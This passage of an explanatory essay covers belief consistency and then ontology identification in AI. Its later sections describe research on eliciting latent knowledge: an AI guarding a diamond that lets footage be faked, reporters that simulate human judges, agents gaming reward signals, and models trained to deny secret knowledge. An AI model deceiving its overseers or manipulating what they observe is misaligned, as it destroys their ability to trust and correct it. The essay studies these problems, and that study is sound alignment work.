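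Her degrees of belief are coherent, so no bookmaker could use them to construct a set of bets that she is sure to lose (a Dutch book). The contradiction appears only when she rounds those degrees to "yes" or "no". So the preface is a problem if we require plain beliefs to be consistent, but not if we require only probabilistic coherence.

Makinson's tentative solution was that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change her beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see what change would be an improvement. She could delete the sentence in the preface, but then she would be overconfident. She could stop believing one of her claims, but she has no idea which one to pick, and whichever she picks is very probably true. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson concluded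 that joining separately acceptable conclusions into one is unreliable when they are uncertain, and that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

A machine can store far more claims than a book contains. If a system held a million claims, each 99.99% likely to be true, we should expect about a hundred of them to be false. Requiring the system to believe that all its claims are true, for the sake of consistency, would force it to believe something almost certainly false.

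### The cost of checking

The straightforward way to test whether beliefs are consistent is to write out a truth table. Each row assigns "true" or "false" to every basic claim, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Each additional basic claim doubles the number of rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 18 minutes for 40 claims, 13 days for 50, and over 36 years for 60.

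A faster computer doesn't help much. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983) criticised his colleagues for idealising the memory of the agents they wrote about, and proposed a theory of minimal rationality. In a calculation he published soon afterwards, he imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, a few trillionths of a trillionth of a second. In twenty billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would check somewhat more than 10⁴¹ rows. It would not finish the table for 138 independent propositions, which has 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and any adult has more than 138 beliefs.

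This calculation applies only to one inefficient method. Modern programs often solve consistency problems with many thousands of basic claims, because practical problems tend to have a structure that lets the program discard huge numbers of rows at once. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Their doubt is a form of the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which remains unproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in their field. For languages that can also express "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

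The same difficulty affects Dutch books. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose somebody sells 100 tickets for 1 each. Every ticket names a different combination of three facts and returns 101 if that combination holds. If at least one combination holds however the facts turn out, anyone who buys the whole set is sure to profit at the seller's expense. But working out whether this is the case is as hard as the general consistency problem. So a seller can have incoherent prices for years without anybody being able to exploit them.

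A system can also be consistent without checking itself. The small program EQUATION, which predicts how far an object falls, computes all its answers from one formula, so they can't contradict one another. A Bayesian network keeps probabilities consistent in a similar way. Storing a probability for every combination of 100 yes-or-no claims would take about 10³⁰ numbers, but if each claim depends directly on at most three others, 800 numbers are enough for the network to define a coherent set of probabilities for all of them. Nobody has to test the network for contradictions, though computing an answer from it can still take exponentially long in bad cases.

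Cherniak's calculation therefore counts more strongly against some versions of the consistency claim than others. A system that collects beliefs from many sources cannot feasibly guarantee that they are consistent by checking every combination. Deriving beliefs from one compact model may be feasible, at least in a domain that has one. But most of what an intelligent system learns comes from outside, in pieces not derived from its model.

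### What logical induction offers

Even a Bayesian network is too demanding if its claims include mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask how sure a reasoner should be that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not worked it out should say about 10%. But if the digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

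Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect coherence with a condition that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market that changes from day to day. A share in a mathematical claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.50 means that the reasoner considers the claim 50% likely. Meanwhile a slow process keeps proving new theorems. Traders study the prices and look for mistakes. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits by a strategy that a computer could work out reasonably quickly. (The technical requirement is that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

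This pushes the prices towards coherence. Suppose, for example, that a very slow computer program takes a number *n* and returns another number. The claims "it returns 0 for this *n*" and "it returns 1 for this *n*" cannot both be true. If the market prices both at 0.60, a trader can sell a share of each, receive 1.20, and have to pay out at most 1. She can repeat this for each new *n*, gaining at least 0.20 each time without ever running the program. Since she could do this forever, a logical inductor must eventually learn that the two prices should add up to no more than 1, often long before it could find out what the program returns.

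Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like this one to show that a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to claims that a far-off digit of π is a 7, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, and its beliefs become fully coherent in the limit. The group also found an algorithm for a logical inductor, so a machine could in principle run one.

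They call their solution theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The algorithm wastes resources and has no way to decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that might take are weak. At any given time its beliefs may still contradict each other, and a trader may still make money from them. The condition rules out only losing money forever to a trader with a fairly simple strategy. A person who keeps fixing the mistakes she has time to find comes closer to this standard than one who refuses to believe anything until she has checked it against everything else.

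### Beliefs in compartments

A logical inductor still keeps all its beliefs in one market, whereas David Lewis thought that people manage their contradictions by keeping the conflicting beliefs apart. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis says he used to believe that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three.

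Lewis explained that his beliefs came in overlapping *fragments*, which guided him on different occasions. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and Lewis let each contain all its own consequences, so the railway ran east–west in the first and the street ran north–south in the second. But he did not allow premises from different fragments to be combined. This rule also blocks the proof that the moon is made of cheese, as long as "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" belong to different fragments. When he put the three beliefs side by side, he at once decided instead that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

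People often seem to use information for some purposes but not for others. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) describes someone who reads that bad weather has cancelled afternoon classes, then walks to the gym and finds it shut for the same reason. He knew enough to predict this, but he did not use what he knew when he decided where to go. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) treats such cases as examples of a single phenomenon. If a single set of beliefs guided everything he did, his walk to the gym would be unexplained.

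Lai also tries to dissolve the preface paradox by appealing to fragmented beliefs. On this view, if the author's beliefs are compartmentalised, they don't all have to be consistent with each other, and if they are unified and she has perfect access to them, she has no reason to write the preface. The second claim is doubtful, because better memory and faster thinking wouldn't make her evidence conclusive. Even if she could recall all 300 of her claims at once, with the evidence for each, she would still be only 99% sure of each one and right to expect a mistake.

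A more basic objection is that talk of fragments explains nothing. We might say that Lewis acted as if the street ran east–west because the fragment containing that belief was active. But in *Against fragmentation*, Norby finds nothing that makes a fragment active except that the person is acting on the beliefs in it. The explanation then amounts to saying that Lewis acted on the belief because he was acting on it. Norby also doubts that psychologists will find real compartments of the right kind, because recall depends so much on cues. A picture of an octopus may remind somebody of facts about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both.

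This is a serious worry for human beings. It also applies to a trained neural network if the only evidence for its compartments is that its outputs differ from one occasion to another. But engineers can also deliberately build a system out of compartments, and then anyone can look up which beliefs belong to which compartment.

### Keeping track of reasons

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that works alongside a problem-solver and records the reasons for each belief. Suppose the traveller at the harbour has one. It has recorded that "the ferry has gone" rests on her assumptions about the timetable, the weather and the time. When she sees the ferry, the system follows the recorded reasons back to these assumptions and withdraws one. It also withdraws every belief that rested on that assumption and has no other support. If she had started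 looking for a hotel because she thought she'd missed the ferry, the system withdraws that plan too.

Doyle's system works with one consistent picture at a time, so it has to choose an assumption to drop, and if it chooses badly it must go back and try another. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version avoids this choice by labelling every conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. After the traveller sees the ferry, the system records only that her three assumptions cannot all hold. It can then reason from each remaining pair side by side: timetable and weather, timetable and time, weather and time. These are the same three groups she had to select from under AGM, but the system doesn't need to select yet. This suits a repairer who does not know which of several parts is broken and wants to work out what each possibility would lead to.

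Tracking every possible set of assumptions can take a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each new assumption. Twenty assumptions form more than a million sets. De Kleer's system does well when conflicts and shared reasons let it skip most of them.

### Cyc gives up on one consistent whole

Cyc is the largest attempt to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team spent decades entering statements in a formal language about subjects such as doors, payments and weather. At first they tried to keep all the statements in one consistent collection. This became harder as the collection grew, since any new statement might conflict with one a colleague had written years earlier about a different subject. The team could prevent such conflicts only by adding endless qualifications.

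Around 1990 the team divided the collection into contexts, which they called *microtheories*. The statements within a context have to be consistent, but statements in different contexts can contradict each other. For example, one context can contain the statement that vampires do not exist, and another, about Bram Stoker's novel, the statement that Count Dracula is a vampire. Contexts form a hierarchy, so the one about the novel can inherit statements about castles and horses from a more general context, and nobody has to enter them again.

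A million statements form about 500 billion pairs. If the statements are divided evenly among a thousand contexts and compared only within each context, about 500 million pairs need checking. The reduction is far greater for groups of three or more statements.

Contexts would be of little use if statements couldn't move between them. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc, developed rules for moving a statement from one context to another and changing it to fit. For example, a shop's price list for 1995 might contain "the chair costs £40". In a context that covers several decades, this has to become "the chair cost £40 in that shop in 1995". If it were copied unchanged, it would be false or contradict the 1996 list.

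### Is local consistency enough?

Whether an arrangement like Cyc's satisfies the consistency claim depends on why its contexts disagree. Dracula causes no real conflict once the system stores "in Stoker's novel, Dracula is a vampire", because that statement and the non-existence of vampires can both belong to one picture of a world that contains novels. Simplifications can be consistent too. A surveyor can treat the ground as flat when she measures a garden and as curved when she measures a country without contradicting herself, if she knows roughly where the flat version stops being good enough. Bach's tired driver, who sees two blobs of light instead of a car, is also using a simplification. In all these cases, the rules for crossing between contexts are the consistent model, or at least the part of it that relates the other parts to each other.

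Lewis's two fragments about Nassau Street, by contrast, concerned the same street in the same sense, so no label could make both right. A system that only kept each fragment consistent could have preserved this mistake forever. To correct it, the system must detect when a task brings the two fragments together, compare them where they overlap, and select which belief to give up. That selection requires a ranking, like Gärdenfors's entrenchment, that covers beliefs from both fragments.

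Rules for moving between contexts can also be inconsistent with one another. For example, suppose a bank has three currency desks. The first gives 2 florins for a crown, the second gives 3 ducats for 2 florins, and the third gives 1.10 crowns for 3 ducats. No desk contradicts itself, and no two desks trade the same pair of currencies. But a customer who starts with one crown and trades at all three desks ends up with 1.10 crowns, and can do it again. The bank has made a Dutch book against itself, and checking each desk separately would not reveal the mistake.

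To prevent this, the bank needs a common standard, such as one list giving the value of each currency, from which every desk works out its rates. In that sense it needs a single model, but the model can be very small. It contains one number per currency and nothing about the desks' customers, opening hours or forged notes, which each desk can record however it likes. Similarly, in a system of many contexts, the things that pass between contexts must fit into one consistent scheme, and the rest only has to be consistent where the system uses it.

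The consistency claim fails if it is read strictly. A finite system cannot fit every new piece of information into one model of everything, and with plain beliefs this is sometimes not a sensible goal. A weaker version holds, but it is still demanding. The system must keep what it reasons from at any one moment consistent, keep track of the contexts its information belongs to, and reconcile contexts when a task draws on more than one. Training on text does not guarantee any of this, so researchers have had to measure how often language models contradict themselves and what else changes when an engineer edits one fact in a model.

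The weaker version leaves open how often a system should look for conflicts that no task has yet exposed. Egan lists how to judge fragmented believers among the questions whose possible answers philosophers have barely explored. How often a system should look probably depends on how much harm a late discovery would do. Lewis's impossible map caused him little trouble because few errands required him to think about the street and the railway together. An engineer planning a bridge to carry one over the other would have to correct the map before construction began.

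## Why might a machine's model of the world fail to match a human one?

A surveyor's coded table of junctions can be consistent and accurate, yet a visitor could not use it to find the station. Logicians' requirements for beliefs govern only how beliefs fit together, so a machine could meet all of them and have nothing in its model that corresponds to stations, diamonds or people. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the part of a machine's model that corresponds to something people have a name for. It is hard partly because we would normally check a translation by asking questions, and a machine can learn to give the answers we would give, whether or not the translation is correct.

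### One world, several lists of things

Bach holds that minds divide the universe into things partly to describe it compactly. He added in the Future of Life Institute conversation that causes depend on this division too, because there have to be separate things before one can change another.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a small world that we can divide in more than one way. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. People who watch it soon start talking about gliders, which are patterns of five "on" cells that regain their shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Listing every cell of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 binary digits. If the grid contains only one glider, giving the glider's position, direction and stage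 in its cycle takes about 18 digits.

A computer can run Conway's Game of Life by applying the rule to every cell, without any concept of a glider, a pattern that moves across the grid. It predicts the grid perfectly, even when two gliders collide and can no longer be described as gliders. The number of gliders follows from what the computer stores, but finding it requires a second program that searches for the pattern. So a machine can have all the information people want without dividing the world in a way that makes that information easy to find.

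Today's AI models may divide simple scenes differently from people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and AI models wrote for abstract puzzles, and found that people were substantially more likely to mention objects. Of the 844 correct rules from AI models, 158 worked without capturing the idea behind the puzzle. However, the wording of a rule is only indirect evidence of what goes on inside a model.

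### Quine and Davidson on translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". She writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life, and the word might refer to either of those instead. Pointing doesn't help, because she can't point to a rabbit without pointing to its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating "the same as", and if she translated that phrase as "part of the same animal as", she could still take "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts.

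Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything a language's speakers would be inclined to say and still be incompatible. He thought no further fact, even about the speakers' brains, would make one manual the correct one.

In later work he gave a general recipe for producing such rivals. In the case of a city, we could read every place name as referring to the spot exactly one kilometre north of the place we thought it named. "Is a bridge" would then apply to whatever lies exactly one kilometre north of a bridge, and every other description would shift in the same way. Every sentence that was true would still be true, so we cannot use their truth to determine which reading is correct.

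Applied to a machine, Quine's argument means that no number of correct answers could prove that its term for diamonds refers to diamonds. If two interpretations of the term agree on every answer the machine could give, people who rely on those answers lose nothing by picking the wrong one. The danger comes from interpretations that agree on every case people have checked but differ on some they haven't. Quine would have considered this a milder problem because more evidence would settle it, but people may have no way to get that evidence.

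In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that another mind might divide up the world in a way we could not understand at all. He asked what could convince us that some creatures have a language we can never translate. To treat their noises as speech, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can only do this by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings. If we could never translate any of the noises, we would have no reason to think they were speech.

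Davidson allowed for smaller differences. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Perhaps he misjudged where the mast was, or perhaps he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You couldn't wonder which unless the two of you agreed about boats, masts and the sea.

Davidson's argument is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, because a system that talks sensibly about boats must agree with us about most of what there is to say about them. It is less reassuring about systems that don't talk. A program that predicts what a security camera will show makes no statements to interpret, and its accuracy is a reason to think it has a model whether or not we can translate it. Davidson might have refused to call the contents of that model beliefs, but this would not make the program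 any easier to check. His argument also allows for a machine that agrees with its owner about walls, cameras and thieves, but treats her diamond and a perfect glass copy as the same thing.

### When a better model replaces the old one

A programmer can avoid the linguist's problem at first by writing the machine's ontology herself. She then knows what every state means and can specify which ones she wants. But a capable machine will replace its ontology as it learns, and the goal she gave it may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. For instance, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the definition no longer applies to anything.

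De Blanc proposes a way to carry a goal over from an old model of the world to a new one when both have a finite number of states. In each model, actions lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. He looks for a function that assigns each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the old model's states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

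To find φ, he adds a second function that converts old states into new ones, and adjusts the pair until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. Start from a state of the new model, convert it to the old model, take an action there, convert the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings too. The score is the sum of all the discrepancies. (De Blanc measures each one by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.)

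In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The first two columns of this table show the correspondence a computer search produced. The last column applies that correspondence to a goal he did not consider.

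| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, and the agent should go to the right end. The other goal becomes less precise. The middle cell is now worth half as much as old cell 2 was, only because it resembles both of the old inner cells about equally. If the programmer had put a charging point in old cell 2, she couldn't tell from that value whether the agent can charge in the middle cell.

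No correspondence could be perfect, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. For example, an agent that steps right from the middle of the new corridor always reaches cell 4. If we use the old model to predict this step, the middle cell becomes old cell 2 or 3, and the step leads to old cell 3 or the old right end. Converting back gives cell 4 a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%. This was the best result of ten searches from random starting points, which ended in several different correspondences that no small change could improve.

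A good score also doesn't guarantee that the goal matches what the programmer meant. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one. The method favours the right end, where the sensor reading is the same as before. De Blanc admits that somebody could, at a stretch, argue for the cell next to it.

In some cases the method has no basis for choosing between correspondences. De Blanc requires the correspondence to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on labels. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond and another for a perfect copy, and nothing the agent can do or see distinguishes them. A correspondence that swaps the two states will score as well as one that doesn't, so the goal of guarding the diamond could become the goal of guarding the copy.

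An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and the agent may instead learn to manipulate the signal that stands in for those changes.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this sort of manipulation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In it, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and motors too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera would show if the AI carried out the plan. The AI then searches for a plan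 whose predicted footage people would approve of.

Some of these plans keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the footage looks just as good. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond, the predictor must have represented the trick somehow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a system to report facts like this, which its model contains but people cannot observe.

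The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result:

- A *direct translator* finds whatever stands for the diamond in the predictor's model. If the model records what is at each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and converts its position into human terms, such as "in the robber's bag".
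- A *human simulator* takes only the plan and the footage, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| An expert thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

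Training adjusts a reporter by comparing its answers with people's labels. Both reporters match all the reliable labels, so the data don't favour the translator. If the footage in cases like the third also fools the labellers, they will answer "yes", and adding those cases will make training favour the simulator.

Better labels help up to a point. A trusted operator could secretly steal the diamond and label the footage truthfully, and a reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would pass this test and fail only on tricks that depend on something no person understands.

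People could try to learn more with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to have some kinds of knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge. They suggest that a system able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take significantly more resources to train than AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. People could instead adopt the machine's own model, if some search could find it. But in the worst case that model has no entry for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict footage and still not know how to label the footage.

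When a machine's model of the world doesn't match a human one, eliciting latent knowledge becomes ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose parts nobody would recognise as concepts than about simple mismatches, such as a model that represents atoms where people think of solid objects.

### A fix and its counterexample

Since answers alone can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also consider how each one computes its answers. They treat the search for a solution as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible situation where that method fails.

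One of the builder's ideas uses the order of the predictor's calculations. Suppose the predictor calculates events in the order they would happen. A thief enters, covers the camera with a fake picture and leaves with the diamond, and much later the picture tears. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the diamond is gone. The human simulator needs the rest of the footage, because a viewer might notice the tear. So the builder penalizes the reporter for every calculation it relies on, whether its own or the predictor's. Honest answers should then incur a smaller penalty.

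The breaker describes a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will steal the real one only if he is certain that nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter can save computation by outputting "yes" as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training cases, where both are always true or both false, training will favour it. The reporter then outputs "yes" for the careful thief before the predictor has computed whether he will steal the diamond.

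In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, most of it for ideas that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published by then. ARC found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One proposal starts from a series of cases in which a thief raises a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, and so on until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change along this series, but the human simulator's switch suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". So we might penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would be a small change that should make an honest reporter's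 answer jump.

A breaker only has to describe a possible machine, not a likely one. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these fixes is guaranteed to work, but not that any of them would fail on a real system. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of the difficulty would come from ontology identification, and mentioned both 5% and 50%.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the breaker's case into a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. In the paper's example, an AI sees reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to answer questions about sunshine, which nobody measured. An evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The paper then considers agents that do as well as possible by the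 training standard, however conditions change.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that performs best in training will be dishonest, because it does best by predicting the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

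The word "may" is important because the theorem rules out certainty but still allows a method that produces honest agents nearly every time. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour some capable agents over others because of how they work inside, the kind of method ARC's builder was trying to design. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty remains even when their ontologies match. They leave open what an honest answer would be when a question is about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

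Experimenters have tried to draw hidden knowledge out of real language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many techniques helped an auditor guess the secret, and the most effective was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that training a model to answer honestly when users encouraged it to deceive raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across their tests. Adding suitable instructions raised it to 65%. They found it harder to improve on asking a model whether its own statements were true.

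Other methods are for questions whose answers people can't check. Some train a model on easy questions and rely on it to answer hard ones honestly too, as engineers would with the vault's reporter. Others need no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) explains that an early and influential method of this kind looks for knowledge inside a model using only logical consistency, but can easily pick up some other prominent feature instead.

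*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of method under harder conditions. In one test, the methods had to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct. Most sorted them by political leaning instead, because that was the more prominent feature inside the model. A left-right sorting can be as consistent as a true-false one, since the denial of a left-wing claim usually sounds right-wing. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so newer models might give different results.

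*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments of varying quality, along with an indication of how good each evaluator is. People then ask the trained model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work if the model has learned what better evaluators get right. But the model could also take "ideal evaluator" to mean an extremely attentive person watching the same footage, in which case it would still be a human simulator.

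All these experiments use facts with ordinary names, such as the user's gender or the answer to a sum. They test whether a model will report something that both it and people can express, so we learn much less from them about facts that the model represents in a form no person would recognise.

### Information with no human name

In a 2020 essay, Christiano called information *inaccessible* if a model has it but people can neither check it nor reliably get the model to report it. For example, a program that predicts what Alice will say next might work out what she is thinking, but we can only check the program against what she says. We have words for what Alice is thinking, but a model might also have information that no human words express, which would be more troubling. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that forecasts society using principles that never mention what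 any individual wants or believes.

A machine's model may contain information that people can't express, even though nobody can give a real example. Anyone who stated the information would show that people can express it, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that no such information exists. Sometimes we may be able to tell that a concept is missing before we know what it is.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "flatworlder" who navigates by two quantities, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. She expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Then a traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The flatworlder has no concept of depth, so her two concepts seem inconsistent. Parisini and colleagues look for this pattern in a trained network by comparing two concepts that people have named with a feature from inside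 the network. If the two named concepts oppose each other and the feature opposes both, the three are *frustrated*, because two things that oppose the same third thing should go together.

Parisini and colleagues simulated a flat world and a round world 50 times each. Frustration was significantly higher in the round world, but only when they gave more weight to the features that affected the network's predictions. Frustration is a warning sign, not a logical contradiction, because three quantities can all oppose one another. After the method finds a suspicious feature, someone still has to identify it as depth.

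A more hopeful argument is that doing the same tasks as people tends to make a machine's model of the world more like theirs. A robot that delivers parcels has to keep track of doors, stairs and dogs, whatever else it represents, and a system that predicts human writing has to keep track of what people write about. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models might mostly use human concepts that we have not yet found inside them.

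A shared task pushes a machine towards human concepts only if the machine also shares the limits that make those concepts useful. People describe Conway's Game of Life in terms of gliders because they can't track 10,000 cells at once, and a machine that can may never need the concept. If this argument is right, human and machine models should match most closely on everyday objects that both have to handle, and least closely where machines predict far better than people can. People would also most need to check what a machine's model contains in those areas.

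## Do trained systems arrive at human concepts on their own?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends the idea that a machine doing human tasks will tend to pick up human concepts. It is the claim that some concepts are so useful in the world that very different minds in the same surroundings will end up with approximately the same ones. If it is true, ontology identification becomes much easier, because a machine's model will usually contain a counterpart to the human concept. The evidence so far supports it only partly. Trained networks sort things into roughly the categories people use, but they often differ from people in how they relate the members of a category to one another and one category to another.

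Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if babies had to consider every meaning that fits, as Quine's linguist does with "gavagai", so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. Researchers also find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have merged networks into a single working one. Wentworth and Lorell take all this as ample evidence that concepts converge in practice, and they want to know when we can count on it.

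### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The bias of a coin is one example. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches of results *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent might meet:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent, one batch gives no further help in predicting the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
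- *Redundancy*: either batch alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, seeing the first batch won't improve your predictions for the second. But the bias doesn't quite satisfy redundancy, because 1,000 flips reveal it only to within about 0.03. The answer to "Did most of the flips land heads?" comes closer to satisfying redundancy, because both batches almost always give the same answer. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because even if you know the answer, you would expect more heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first than after seeing 600.

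A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can measure the temperature from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give us almost no help in predicting those in a distant one. The coin's bias is also close to natural if we round it.

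Their main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever the rest of Bob's model is like. Suppose Bob knew his own latent but was still unsure of Alice's. Alice can work hers out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone and get the same answer. Bob could therefore learn something about *X*₂ from *X*₁ that he couldn't learn from his latent, which mediation rules out.

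Alice also needs redundancy for this guarantee. Bob might memorise the whole first batch and use that as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation, or he might do the same with the second. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to translate into any model Bob might have only if he could work out her latent from either batch alone. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they can translate in both directions.

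The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, somebody who has seen the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most of the first batch landed heads. Somebody who is 99.3% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question has the same uncertainty. Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows only the bias has at most twice this uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

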